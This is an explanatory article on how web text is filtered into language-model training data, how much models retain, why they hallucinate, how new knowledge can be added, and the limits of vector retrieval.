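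Small developers face a similar problem. A large company can pay $60 million a year for one platform's posts or buy millions of books, while a university group usually depends on what Common Crawl can collect for free. Payment could help writers and publishers keep producing the material developers want, but it would do little for a developer who can't afford it, unless the law or the licences made separate provision for research.

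## How collected pages become training text

A crawler saves the code of a web page, which may include menus, adverts and cookie notices around a short article. Before training, developers run this code through a series of programs that extract the text, select languages, remove copies and discard pages that look low in quality. Very little of the text remains. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) extracted 240 trillion tokens from everything Common Crawl had saved before 2023, and their final training set, DCLM, contained 3.8 trillion, less than 2% of that total.

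### What happens to 100 tokens

FineWeb, Hugging Face's collection of English web pages, is one of the best-documented examples. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) evaluated each step by training small models on different versions of the text and giving them all the same tests. The paper doesn't report how much text there was before the first filters, so the table below starts from the 240 trillion tokens reported by Li and colleagues, which come from much of the same archive.

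| Stage | Tokens left | Out of every 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All extracted text | about 240 trillion | 100 |
| English pages that pass the first rules | 36 trillion | 15 |
| After removing near-copies within each crawl | 20 trillion | 8 |
| After further rules (FineWeb) | 15 trillion | 6 |
| After a quality classifier (FineWeb-Edu) | 1.3 trillion | 0.5 |

The starting figure is rough, but *Olmo 3* reports losing about the same share with similar filters. At the second stage, 38.8 billion (15.4%) of the original 252.6 billion documents remained.

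The first step is to extract the text from each page. Common Crawl supplies a plain-text version, but it includes many menus and standard notices. Other programs try to keep only the main text. In *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025), deleting only the code left about 100 billion tokens per crawl, while a program called Trafilatura kept 45 billion. Li and colleagues measured the benefit of careful extraction with a combined score from 22 tests, where 0 means random guessing and 100 means perfect answers. Models trained on Common Crawl's plain text scored 20.7, and those trained on carefully extracted text scored 24.1 to 24.5.

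Next, a program estimates which language each page is in. FineWeb keeps a page only if the program gives English a score of at least 0.65. According to *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a companion dataset in other languages, about 40% of pages pass this filter. Tests in English can't measure what a model loses when the other 60% are removed.

FineWeb also uses a blocklist to drop adult sites and a first set of rules to drop pages with too few words or too much repetition. About 40 in 100 documents are in English and only about 15 get through, so these steps must remove more than half of the English documents. Penedo and colleagues found that the language filter, blocklist and first rules together clearly improved test scores.

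### Finding copies

A press release may appear on a hundred sites with a different heading on each, so looking only for identical pages would miss most of the copies. FineWeb uses a method called MinHash. It breaks each page into all its sequences of five consecutive words, turns every sequence into a number with a fixed formula, and records the smallest number. If two pages share a fraction $s$ of their combined sequences, the chance that their smallest numbers match is also $s$. The program repeats this with 112 different formulas, arranged in 14 groups of eight, and treats two pages as copies if all eight numbers match in any group. The probability of that is

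$$P = 1 - (1 - s^8)^{14}$$

Two pages that share half their sequences have about a 5% chance of counting as copies. The chance rises to 77% if they share three quarters of their sequences, and to over 99.9% if they share nine tenths.

Removing copies across all 96 crawls at once barely improved the test scores. To find out why, Penedo and colleagues looked at a crawl from 2013. The remaining pages had no copy in any later crawl, and a model trained on them did worse than one trained on the removed pages. The remaining pages included more adverts, lists of keywords and badly formatted text. Good pages often stay online for years and appear in many crawls, so a page without a copy was more likely to be junk. Penedo and colleagues therefore removed copies only within each crawl, which left 20 trillion tokens and raised the scores to the level of RefinedWeb, a strong open dataset of the time.

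As a result, the final datasets contain much less distinct text than their size suggests. In *Nemotron-CC*, a paper from the chip company Nvidia, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) estimate that DCLM contains about 1 trillion tokens of distinct text and FineWeb-Edu 0.2 trillion. On the table's scale, FineWeb-Edu's distinct text is less than a tenth of a token.

*Olmo 3* removed copies across all its crawls, which cut its web documents from 38.7 billion to 9.7 billion. It then deliberately repeated some pages, using the best up to seven times and leaving out the worst. This seems more sensible, because the number of repetitions depends on estimated quality rather than on how often a crawler happened to visit.

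### Rules about punctuation and line length

After removing copies, Penedo and colleagues filtered FineWeb with more rules, some of them from C4, an older dataset whose makers deleted every line that didn't end in a punctuation mark. That rule raised scores on a test of common-sense reasoning more than any other C4 rule, but it also removed about 30% of the text. Penedo and colleagues replaced it with three milder rules, which remove a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in repeated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together they removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1%.

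These rules would also throw out a good table of well depths. A line such as "Well 7, 212 ft, sandstone" has 25 characters and no full stop, so a page of such lines fails two of the three tests. The rules would also remove many species lists, parts catalogues and poems. *Olmo 3* describes a similar rule that drops any academic PDF that is more than 30% tables or 20% numbers.

### How a quality classifier learns what to keep

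The largest cut comes from a quality classifier, a small program that gives each page a score. To build FineWeb-Edu's classifier, Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They used a smaller model to turn each page into a list of numbers representing its content, then fitted a formula on 410,000 of the pages to predict Llama's score from those numbers. They ran the formula over all 15 trillion tokens, which took 6,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip, and kept the pages that scored at least 3.

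The classifier's F1 score was 82% on the 50,000 pages held back for testing. This score combines the share of pages kept by the classifier that Llama would also have kept with the share of pages Llama would have kept that the classifier kept too. If the two shares were equal, the classifier would be discarding 18% of the pages that Llama would have kept. Llama can also misjudge pages, and the F1 score doesn't count those mistakes.

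A small model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions, compared with 46% for one trained on FineWeb. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the scores were 37% and 33%. Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so both models were still weak.

Li and colleagues used a simpler classifier that looks at words and pairs of words. They trained it on about 200,000 examples of good text and the same number of random web pages, and it learned which words are more typical of the good examples. They then kept the top 10% of pages, which raised the combined test score of the model trained on them from 27.5 to 30.2.

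The choice of good examples made a large difference. In tests with larger models, Wikipedia articles gave a score of 35.7. Li and colleagues got 41.0 by combining popular answers from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum for simple explanations, with a collection of instructions and answers written largely by GPT-4. "Quality" here means similarity to text that helps a model do well on exams. Human judgements of quality were of little use for choosing training text, and keeping the pages with the most important links pointing to them gave worse results than using no classifier.

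### Useful text that filters discard

The FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers mostly choose different pages, which suggests that classifiers can't reliably recognise good text. When Su and colleagues compared the two on one crawl, at least one classifier rated 11.4 million pages highly, but both chose only 10.1% of these. The FineWeb-Edu classifier would have discarded 84% of the pages that DCLM's chose, and DCLM's would have discarded 78% of FineWeb-Edu's.

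Much of this discarded text was useful. Su and colleagues combined DCLM's classifier with two of their own and kept any page that at least one of the three rated highly. This raised the share of text they classed as high-quality to 25%, compared with 9% to 14% for each classifier alone, and average test scores improved slightly. They also found that ordinary filtering rules removed 18.1% of the tokens that the FineWeb-Edu classifier rated highly. When they exempted those pages from the rules, the MMLU score rose from 54.1% to 57.5%, and the average on the other tests hardly changed.

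Expert pages are at particular risk of removal by the FineWeb-Edu classifier. Penedo and colleagues prompted Llama to focus on primary- and middle-school knowledge, because otherwise it favoured highly technical pages such as research paper abstracts. An engineer's notes on drilling through sandstone could easily score low for being too advanced. The classifier also reduced the share of pages about business, law, entertainment and travel.

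The evidence on dialects is less direct. Penedo and colleagues found that their model trained on FineWeb predicted tweets in African American English better than their model trained on FineWeb-Edu, so the classifier probably removed text similar to those tweets. The FineWeb model also did better on Reddit and on 4chan, an anonymous message board, so the classifier may simply be removing informal writing. That would remove a disproportionate share of a dialect if people write it mainly in informal places. The experiment doesn't show how many pages in the dialect the classifier removed.

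Pages in small languages can be misidentified before any quality filter is applied. The standard version of fastText, the language-identification program used for FineWeb and *Olmo 3*, can identify 176 languages, so a page in any of the thousands of others will get the wrong label or a low score. Accuracy is excellent for the largest languages. *CORTEX* (2026) reports that, on one benchmark, the program recognised every English document and 98.4% of the Chinese ones, but this result doesn't show how well it handles a language with a few hundred web pages.

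Developers also change the balance of topics after filtering. For *Olmo 3*, developers trained many tiny models on different mixtures and used the results to calculate which mixture would do best on their tests. The chosen mixture had a much larger share of science and software than the web does. Average performance improved, although scores fell slightly on 13 of 54 tasks. This method is reasonable if the tests cover what users want, but none of the tests would show that a model had lost rare knowledge, such as the only account of how to repair a certain loom.

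Strict filtering suits short training runs better than long ones. A run of 1 trillion tokens can use only the best pages, while a run of 15 trillion tokens on the DCLM dataset would repeat the same text many times. Su and colleagues therefore built a dataset with four times as much distinct web text as DCLM, plus 1.9 trillion tokens that a model had rewritten from web text. In short runs, models trained on the two datasets scored about the same on MMLU. In a run of 15 trillion tokens, about half of them from the new dataset, their model scored 70.3%, compared with 65.3% for a Llama model of the same size trained on as much text. Developers with large budgets have good reason to keep some of the text that earlier filters discarded.

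### How much of the web AI has written

Since late 2022, collected pages have included a growing amount of text written by chatbots. For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) took 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl crawls between January 2021 and July 2026. They ran all 490,000 through Open Pangram, a program that looks for patterns typical of AI writing. It flagged 10% of the July 2026 sample as written or substantially edited by AI, and 35% of pages with a publication date after the release of ChatGPT.

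The share depends strongly on the type of site. In the 2026 samples, Open Pangram flagged 9.4% of pages on .com addresses and 4.6% on .org, but only 1.0% on .edu and 0.8% on .gov (about five pages out of 669). The .edu and .gov figures are within about half a percentage point of what the program flagged on the same kinds of site in early 2021, when chatbots could have written hardly any pages.

Across all sites, Open Pangram flagged around 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, nearly all of them presumably by mistake. The Pew Research Center also ran 62,370 pages through a commercial detector from the same company, and the two detectors agreed on 96% of them. High agreement is easy to reach because most pages are clearly human. The study gives a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.61. This implies that two detectors flagging pages at random at the same rates would have agreed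 on about 90%. The detectors are therefore much better at showing a trend than at judging a single page.

Pew also warns against applying the 35% to all new pages. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date that a program can read, so in a sample of 10,000 pages, the 35% is based on at most about 1,500. Those pages are not a random selection, because news articles and blog posts usually have dates, while shop listings and reference pages often don't.

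*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal et al., 2026) reached the same figure as Pew with a different method. It used the Internet Archive and found AI-generated or AI-assisted text on 35% of newly published websites. Pew treats this as broad support for its own result. Both studies found that a large part of new text involves AI, but the exact match is probably a coincidence. Dolezal and colleagues counted websites up to mid-2025, and Pew counted dated pages a year later, when the share had probably changed.

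A newer and larger study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, gives a much higher figure for the web as a whole. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined 5.1 million pages in all languages and estimated that 24% of those crawled in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. They used texts of known origin and pages from before 2022 to correct for the detectors' mistakes. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year until January 2025 and has grown by 8.1 points a year since then.

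It isn't clear why this is more than twice Pew's figure. Language can't explain it, since Visokay and colleagues found that AI text was more common in English. AI pages that Open Pangram missed could explain part of the gap, but if it wrongly flags 1% of human pages, it would have to miss about 60% of AI pages to turn a true 24% into 10%. Differences in the pages may also matter. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, while Pew used Common Crawl's plain text, in which menus and notices could make AI writing in a short article harder to detect. The higher estimate is probably better for pages with substantial text, because it corrects for both missed AI pages and wrongly flagged human pages.

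AI text is most common on sites that few others link to, such as those of small businesses and local clubs. Visokay and colleagues found it on 27.5% of pages in the least connected group and 11.6% in the most connected. A filter that favoured well-connected sites would remove some of it, but Li and colleagues found that such a filter makes models worse. A quality classifier could even raise the share of AI text. DCLM trained its classifier on answers written by GPT-4, and *Olmo 3* added conversations with ChatGPT to its examples of good text. Such a classifier may well score a fluent chatbot article higher than a clumsy page by someone who knows the subject.

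### Model collapse

Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy that can happen when developers train each new model on the output of earlier ones. Suppose there are 100 pages about baking bread, and two of them describe a rye loaf from one village. A model that learns these proportions perfectly will write about the rye loaf 2% of the time. If it writes 100 new pages, the chance that none of them mentions the loaf is

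$$0.98^{100} \approx 13\%$$

Now suppose the next model trains only on the new pages. If three of them mention the loaf, that model will write about it 3% of the time. If none do, neither that model nor any later one can learn about it. The number of pages that mention the loaf rises and falls by chance with each generation. The chance that it has reached zero is slightly over 50% after five generations and about 70% after ten.

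Real models can lose rare material faster because they often overproduce common answers. If the first model mentioned the loaf half as often as its training pages did, the chance of losing it in the first round would rise from 13% to 37%.

Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, showed model collapse in experiments where each generation's output replaced the earlier training text. Rare material disappeared first, and later models produced increasingly narrow and faulty text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, prevented the collapse in their experiments by keeping the original human text and adding each generation's output to it.

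In the bread example, if the 100 original pages stay in the collection and each of ten models adds 100 more, there will be 1,100 pages, including the original two about the rye loaf. The loaf's share of the pages can fall from 2% to as little as 0.2%, but it can't reach zero. The loaf may still become too rare for a model to remember well.

Current practice is much closer to the second experiment, because developers keep old crawls and add new ones. *Olmo 3* uses 104 crawls, up to December 2024. Estimated backward from the growth rates of Visokay and colleagues, the share of pages containing AI text would have been about 11% in December 2024 and lower in earlier crawls. People also choose and correct much of the AI text they publish, which can add information that the model didn't have. A sudden collapse of what models already know therefore seems unlikely.

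New subjects are more exposed to errors from generated pages, because older crawls can't cover them. If people publish mostly chatbot articles about a new drug or programming tool, a mistake may spread from one generated page to another until it looks as if many people had confirmed it. Careful filtering could help, but only if someone who has used the drug or tool has written about it and the filters keep that page.

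## How much a model retains from what it was trained on

Whether a model retains a fact depends heavily on how often the fact appeared in its training data. Any large model can name the capital of Australia, which appears on a huge number of pages, but a model usually can't give the depth of a particular well if the figure appeared on only one page.

### How many facts fit in a model

*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) uses a short counting argument to show that every model has a limit. Suppose a model has to learn the answers to $K$ questions, each with $V$ possible answers. There are $V^K$ possible sets of answers, and the model needs a different setting of its parameters for each set. If it has $W$ parameters of $b$ bits each, it has at most $2^{bW}$ settings, so it can fit any set of answers only if

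$$bW \ge K \log_2 V$$

A birthday has 366 possible values, so storing one takes about 8.5 bits. Models are commonly trained with 16 bits per parameter, so each parameter could in theory store almost two birthdays.

Real models store much less. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much by training small models on biographies of invented people. Each biography gives a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. A program chose these at random, except for the place of work, which follows from the employer. A model therefore can't work out one fact from another and has to store them all. The information about each person, including a choice of two pronouns but not the name, comes to

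$$\log_2(2 \times 67{,}200 \times 200 \times 300 \times 100 \times 263) \approx 47.6 \text{ bits}$$

The numbers after the 2 are the possible birth dates, birth cities, universities, subjects and employers.

Allen-Zhu and Li used each model's predictions to calculate how many bits of information it had learned. When every fact appeared 1,000 times during training, usually in different words, the best models stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. When every fact appeared 100 times, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter.

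At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store 16 billion bits, enough for about 336 million of these people, or 1.7 billion separate facts, not counting the names. But each biography is about 70 tokens long, so showing the model all of them 1,000 times would take around 23 trillion tokens. Llama 3's training set has 15 trillion, and most facts in it appear far fewer than 1,000 times.

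Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that a model with 7 billion parameters could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain. That is a bold extrapolation, because their largest models had about 500 million parameters. It also relies on their guess, not a measurement, that the roughly 20 billion words in those sources contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge.

In another experiment, seven eighths of the training text consisted of biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom the model saw at most once. After 100 exposures to the useful biographies, the model had stored only a twentieth as much from them as it did without the extra text. When the useful biographies carried a special marker, it stored half as much. Filler that repeated the same few facts did no harm. These results support filtering, but the harmful text consisted of clear facts that came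 up too rarely for the model to learn them, and much of the web fits that description.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, report a higher capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter, but their figure counts everything a model retains about its training data, including information it couldn't use to answer a question. They trained models on strings of 64 tokens chosen at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each string contained $64 \times 11 = 704$ bits and had no pattern to learn. They then calculated how many fewer bits a computer would need to encode the strings with the trained model's help. The result also depends on the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method with random labels and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. Of the three figures, 2 bits is the most relevant to facts that a model can use.

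Even at 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold only about 29 billion bits. If it trained on 15 trillion tokens, it would have one bit for about every 520 tokens, so it could store only a tiny part of the text word for word. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, then memorised less of each passage and got better at predicting text they had not seen. Losing details therefore seems to be part of how a model learns general patterns.

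### Why models lose rare facts

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) measured how a model's accuracy depends on the number of relevant training documents. For a question about where Dante was born, a document counted as relevant if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents, and over 55% when there were about 10,000. These counts overstate how many documents were useful, since only a third of those the researchers checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question.

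Questions about rare facts might just be harder, so Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions for which they had removed many documents. People who could read the background text did best on questions with few relevant documents, the opposite of the pattern in models.

Adding more text of the same kind would not help models much with rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues compared five training collections and found that facts rare in one were nearly always rare in the others (the rank correlations were between 0.87 and 0.97), so a new collection would mostly add more copies of common facts. Larger models did better, but on the observed trend a model would need $10^{18}$ parameters to match people on rare questions. The paper's introduction gives $10^{15}$ instead. The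 thousandfold difference makes the estimate very rough, but either number would have made relying on size alone far too expensive.

*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys how models lose rare knowledge. Each appearance of a fact changes the parameters only slightly, and the many adjustments for common facts can outweigh the few for a rare one. Facts about similar people or places can also interfere with each other. Developers may lose more knowledge when they compress a finished model to make it cheaper to run. In Allen-Zhu and Li's tests, reducing each parameter from 16 bits to 8 made almost no difference, but reducing it to 4 cut the stored knowledge by more than half.

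### What newer models recall without searching

Models have improved a great deal since BLOOM. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a hacking contest run by a student group at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o had some information about the contest but invented the names of its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real ones, and by April 2026 several models could name challenges from several years of the contest.

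Li tested 201 models on about 1,300 questions about facts ranging from well known to very obscure. Among 93 open models, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of parameter count. Li's figures imply a gain of about 15 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. Newer models did not do significantly better than older ones of the same size, although on reasoning tests small new models often match much larger old ones. Li concludes that developers can fit reasoning skills into fewer and fewer parameters but cannot do the same with facts.

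The link between a model's size and how much it retains is probably weaker than it looks, because Li removed questions that a stronger model got wrong and a weaker one got right. Even the largest open model, with 1.6 trillion parameters, could not reliably name both the field and a real piece of work of a computer scientist with only 10 to 50 citations.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) suggests that models often retain facts that they fail to produce. It tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and separated what a model had encoded in its parameters from what it could recall when asked. The strongest models had encoded more than 95% of the facts. Most of their failures were on rare facts and on questions that reversed the order in which the training text gave the information. Models recalled more when they could reason before answering. The 95% figure can't be applied to local surveys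 or technical reports, because Wikipedia is among the most widely copied sources on the web.

Standard tests of recall give much lower scores, partly because their makers choose questions that models get wrong. OpenAI's SimpleQA, introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), has 4,326 short questions, and GPT-4o and Claude each answered fewer than half correctly when it came out. Some of its reference answers were wrong, so *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) replaced it with 1,000 checked questions. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) also kept only questions that were difficult for models, although Wikipedia contains all the answers. These tests are useful for comparing models, but not for estimating what share of all facts a model has retained.

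### The reversal curse

A model may be able to give a fact in one direction but not the other. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed this by giving models extra training on sentences about invented celebrities. Each celebrity appeared either only in sentences that put the name first, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", or only in sentences that put the description first. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), a model trained on a name-first sentence and then given the description was no more likely to produce the right name than random words.

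Next-token prediction largely explains this. Barrington's name comes before the film in the training sentence, so the model learns to predict the film from her name but never has to predict her name from the film.

Other training methods can greatly reduce the problem. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model that learns partly by filling gaps using the text on both sides. On one kind of reversed question, Llama scored 0% and GLM about 80%. Extra training with a new method then raised Llama's score by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping the words within each name in their usual order. These models did far better on reversed questions without doing worse on standard tests.

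More text doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because a rare fact may appear in only one order however large the training set is. Rewriting the text can help, especially if some versions state the facts in the opposite order. Varied wording also helps with questions in the original order. In earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li, models trained on one fixed biography per person could recite the biographies but answer almost no questions about them. The 2026 results on Wikipedia facts show that newer models still have trouble with reversed questions, although they have usually encoded the fact.

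### Why models make up answers

When a model can't recall a fact, it often gives a plausible false answer, which researchers call a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would produce such errors even if every training document were true. Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are the only mention of a person's birthday. Then about 20% of the birthday statements in new text from the same source will be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen, according to a standard statistical rule called Good–Turing estimation. If the model imitates the text accurately, about 20% of its own birthday statements will be about such people. It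 will have to guess those dates, and nearly all the guesses will be wrong.

The formal argument starts from an easier task, sorting true statements from false ones. Take an equal mix of the two, and call a statement true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's own statements that are false, and $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is the share of the mix that this method sorts wrongly. $|V|/|E|$ is the ratio of possible true statements to possible false ones, about 1/364 for birthdays. The last term, $\delta$, measures how much the model's probabilities differ from those in the training text. In the birthday example, the method cannot recognise the 20% of true statements that the model has never seen. If it rejects them all, it gets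 10% of the mix wrong, because only half of the mix is true. With $\delta$ at zero, the formula gives $2 \times 0.10 - 0.003 \approx 0.20$, so at least about 20% of the model's birthday statements will be false.

This result assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real text does contain errors, but they would raise the model's error rate, not lower it. The assumption that the facts follow no pattern matters more. It is reasonable for birthdays, but a model can often work out an unseen fact from others, such as the country of a town from the language of its street names. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) presents an earlier version of the argument. Its basic bound gives no information once the training set is large enough compared with the number of possible statements missing from it, as *Innovation* (2026) points out. Avoiding this requires another assumption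 about how likely each fact is to appear.

The most important assumption is that the model's probabilities still match its training text. This is roughly true after pretraining, but developers then train models further and can teach them to decline questions. A model that always said "I don't know" would make no errors. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of the test subjects correctly. Llama gave false descriptions of 30% and declined to answer about 31% of the time, while Gemma gave false descriptions of 58.7% and declined less than 3% of the time. The amount a model has retained therefore doesn't determine how often a finished chatbot makes things up.

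Kalai and colleagues think models keep guessing because most tests reward it. If a right answer scores one point and a wrong answer scores zero, a blind guess at someone's birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average, while admitting ignorance scores zero. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise the average score only when the model was more likely to be right than wrong. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes a test of recall that does penalise wrong answers. But a model can also be too cautious. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined to answer about half of the questions in the *KGHaluBench* test.

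### Adding knowledge to a finished model

A model's training cutoff is the date when its developers stopped adding text. Olmo 3 came out in 2025, but its newest web crawl is from December 2024, so it could not learn about events in 2025 from its crawls. Training data is also likely to cover the last few months before a cutoff poorly, because people keep writing about an event for years and the data includes only the first pages about it.

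Developers can train a new model from scratch on newer text, but they then pay for all of pretraining again. Continuing to train the existing model is cheaper but can work badly. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, using 3,449 SimpleQA questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. The model answered 7.4% correctly at first and only 15.9% after repeated training on the relevant articles, even though those articles were almost certainly in its original training data.

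The difficulty grows with the amount of new material. When Lin and colleagues trained the model on up to 16 times as many articles, still less than 2% of Wikipedia, it recalled far fewer of the original facts. Making each adjustment to the parameters about 30 times larger gave the model more scope to learn new facts but damaged its existing abilities.

Mixing in more ordinary pretraining text restored the old abilities and, unexpectedly, the new facts. Lin and colleagues don't know why. Varied text may make the model better at absorbing new facts, or it may restore an ability the model needs to answer the questions. The added text means that updates take more computation. In their largest test, only 2.5% of the training steps used material based on the original set of articles, while nearly half used ordinary pretraining text.

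Extra training on new information can also make a model less reliable about other things. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Gekhman and others in which such training reduced false answers at first but later increased them.

### Active Reading

Lin and colleagues found a much better way to teach a model from a given set of documents. In Active Reading, the model first suggests ways to study a document, such as putting events on a timeline, explaining an idea by analogy or linking a person to related facts. It then carries out each suggestion, and the researchers train it on the resulting text. They compared Active Reading with simpler methods on the same 3,449 questions.

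| How the model learned from the articles | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 7.4% |
| Repeating the articles | 15.9% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% |
| Questions and answers based on the articles | 47.9% |
| Active Reading | 66.3% |
| No extra training, but with the article in front of it | 65.9% |

The model did as well from memory as the original model did when given the article. A larger model given the article scored 90.6%, so some of the remaining errors came from the small model's limited reading ability.

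Each method that wrote new text produced about 4 billion words. The articles made up roughly 0.1% of Wikipedia's 6 million, so each one got around 700,000 words, or about a thousand rewritings of an average-length article. That is close to the 1,000 exposures that Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed. But repetition isn't enough by itself, and Lin and colleagues attribute Active Reading's advantage to its variety, since the simpler methods produced text that contained most of the answers but varied much less.

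They then applied the method to all of Wikipedia, producing 1 trillion tokens. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model on these tokens four times, together with an equal amount of ordinary text, and called the result WikiExpert. The table shows its percentage scores on the full SimpleQA and on two sets of more common questions.

| Model | Parameters | SimpleQA | NaturalQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
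| Llama | 8 billion | 7.3 | 29.0 | 64.3 |
| WikiExpert | 8 billion | 23.5 | 31.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama | 405 billion | 17.1 | 41.5 | 82.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 24.9 | 40.0 | 82.9 |

WikiExpert did better on rare facts than a 405-billion-parameter model, which is 50 times its size. Its extra training took about $4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, roughly 1% of the compute needed to train the larger model on 15 trillion tokens. The comparison favours WikiExpert, because about 80% of SimpleQA's answers are in the encyclopedia it was trained on. It remained far behind the larger models on common questions.

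A model of a given size can therefore retain much more than usual if its training text covers each fact often enough and in enough ways. This weakens Li's conclusion that a model's size largely determines how many facts it can recall, but size still seems to matter. WikiExpert correctly answered at most 29% of the questions that Wikipedia answers, compared with 66% for the model that studied a few thousand articles. Both models trained on a similar number of tokens per article, but WikiExpert studied about a thousand times as many articles, which probably left less room in the model for each one.

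## Finding information at the time of a question

A model doesn't need to retain a fact that it can look up when somebody asks. Some systems search a collection their developers have prepared, such as a company's files or a copy of Wikipedia. Others search the live web, open pages and search again. Either way, the system has to find the right document, and the model has to pick the right detail out of it.

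### Searching a prepared collection

Many systems follow the design in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). A program splits the collection into short passages. A small language model called an encoder then turns each passage into a vector, a list of perhaps 768 numbers that represents its meaning. When a question arrives, another encoder turns it into a vector $q$ of the same length. The system scores each passage vector $p$ by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results:

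$$q \cdot p = q_1p_1 + q_2p_2 + \dots + q_{768}p_{768}$$

The system then puts the text of the highest-scoring passages, perhaps five, into the model's input along with the question. It uses a mathematical shortcut to find these passages, at least approximately, without scoring the whole collection.

Vector search can match a question about spectacles to a passage about glasses. Older methods such as BM25 look for words that the question and the passage share, and give rare words more weight. Both can fail because documents are split into passages. If a report names a well in its heading and gives the depth two pages later, the passage with the depth may not mention the well. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) tests a design in which the model searches a collection's raw text with command-line tools, without an index.

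### Why vector search misses documents

A vector with a fixed number of entries can't represent every possible combination of relevant documents. Suppose each vector has two entries, so it can be drawn as an arrow on a flat page. Four people's profiles have arrows pointing north, east, south and west, and the system returns the two profiles whose arrows are closest in direction to the question's arrow. A question pointing north-east returns the north and east profiles. But if a question asks which two people play chess, and the answer is the north and south profiles, no arrow for that question can return exactly those two, because any arrow halfway between them points east or west. Moving the four profile arrows changes which pairs are impossible, but at least two of the six pairs always are. With a third entry, the arrows can point to the corners of a triangular pyramid, and every pair becomes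 possible.

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a general version of this. Suppose a collection has $n$ documents, every possible set of $k$ documents is the right answer to some question, and relevant documents must outscore all others by at least $2\gamma$. The questions' vectors must then be at least $2\gamma$ apart, and only a limited number of such vectors fit in $d$ dimensions. Comparing volumes gives

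$$d \ge \frac{\ln \binom{n}{k}}{\ln(1 + 1/\gamma)}$$

With $\gamma = 0.1$, vectors need at least 12 dimensions for a search to be able to return any possible pair from a million documents. To return any possible set of 1,000 from a billion documents, they need at least 6,177. The largest vectors used in research have about 4,096 dimensions, and web search engines mostly use fewer than 1,000.

Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, showed that large collections are less of a problem than this suggests. The number of dimensions needed for the best possible separation grows roughly as $k \ln(n/k)$, so when $k$ is small, going from a million documents to a billion adds only about half as many dimensions again. They also found that the largest achievable $\gamma$ is about $1/(2\sqrt{k})$, or 0.016 for sets of 1,000, so a gap of $\gamma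 = 0.1$ is impossible for sets that large in any number of dimensions. Using 0.016 in the formula instead lowers the minimum from 6,177 dimensions to about 3,600. That is still a lot, but real users ask for only a tiny fraction of the possible sets.

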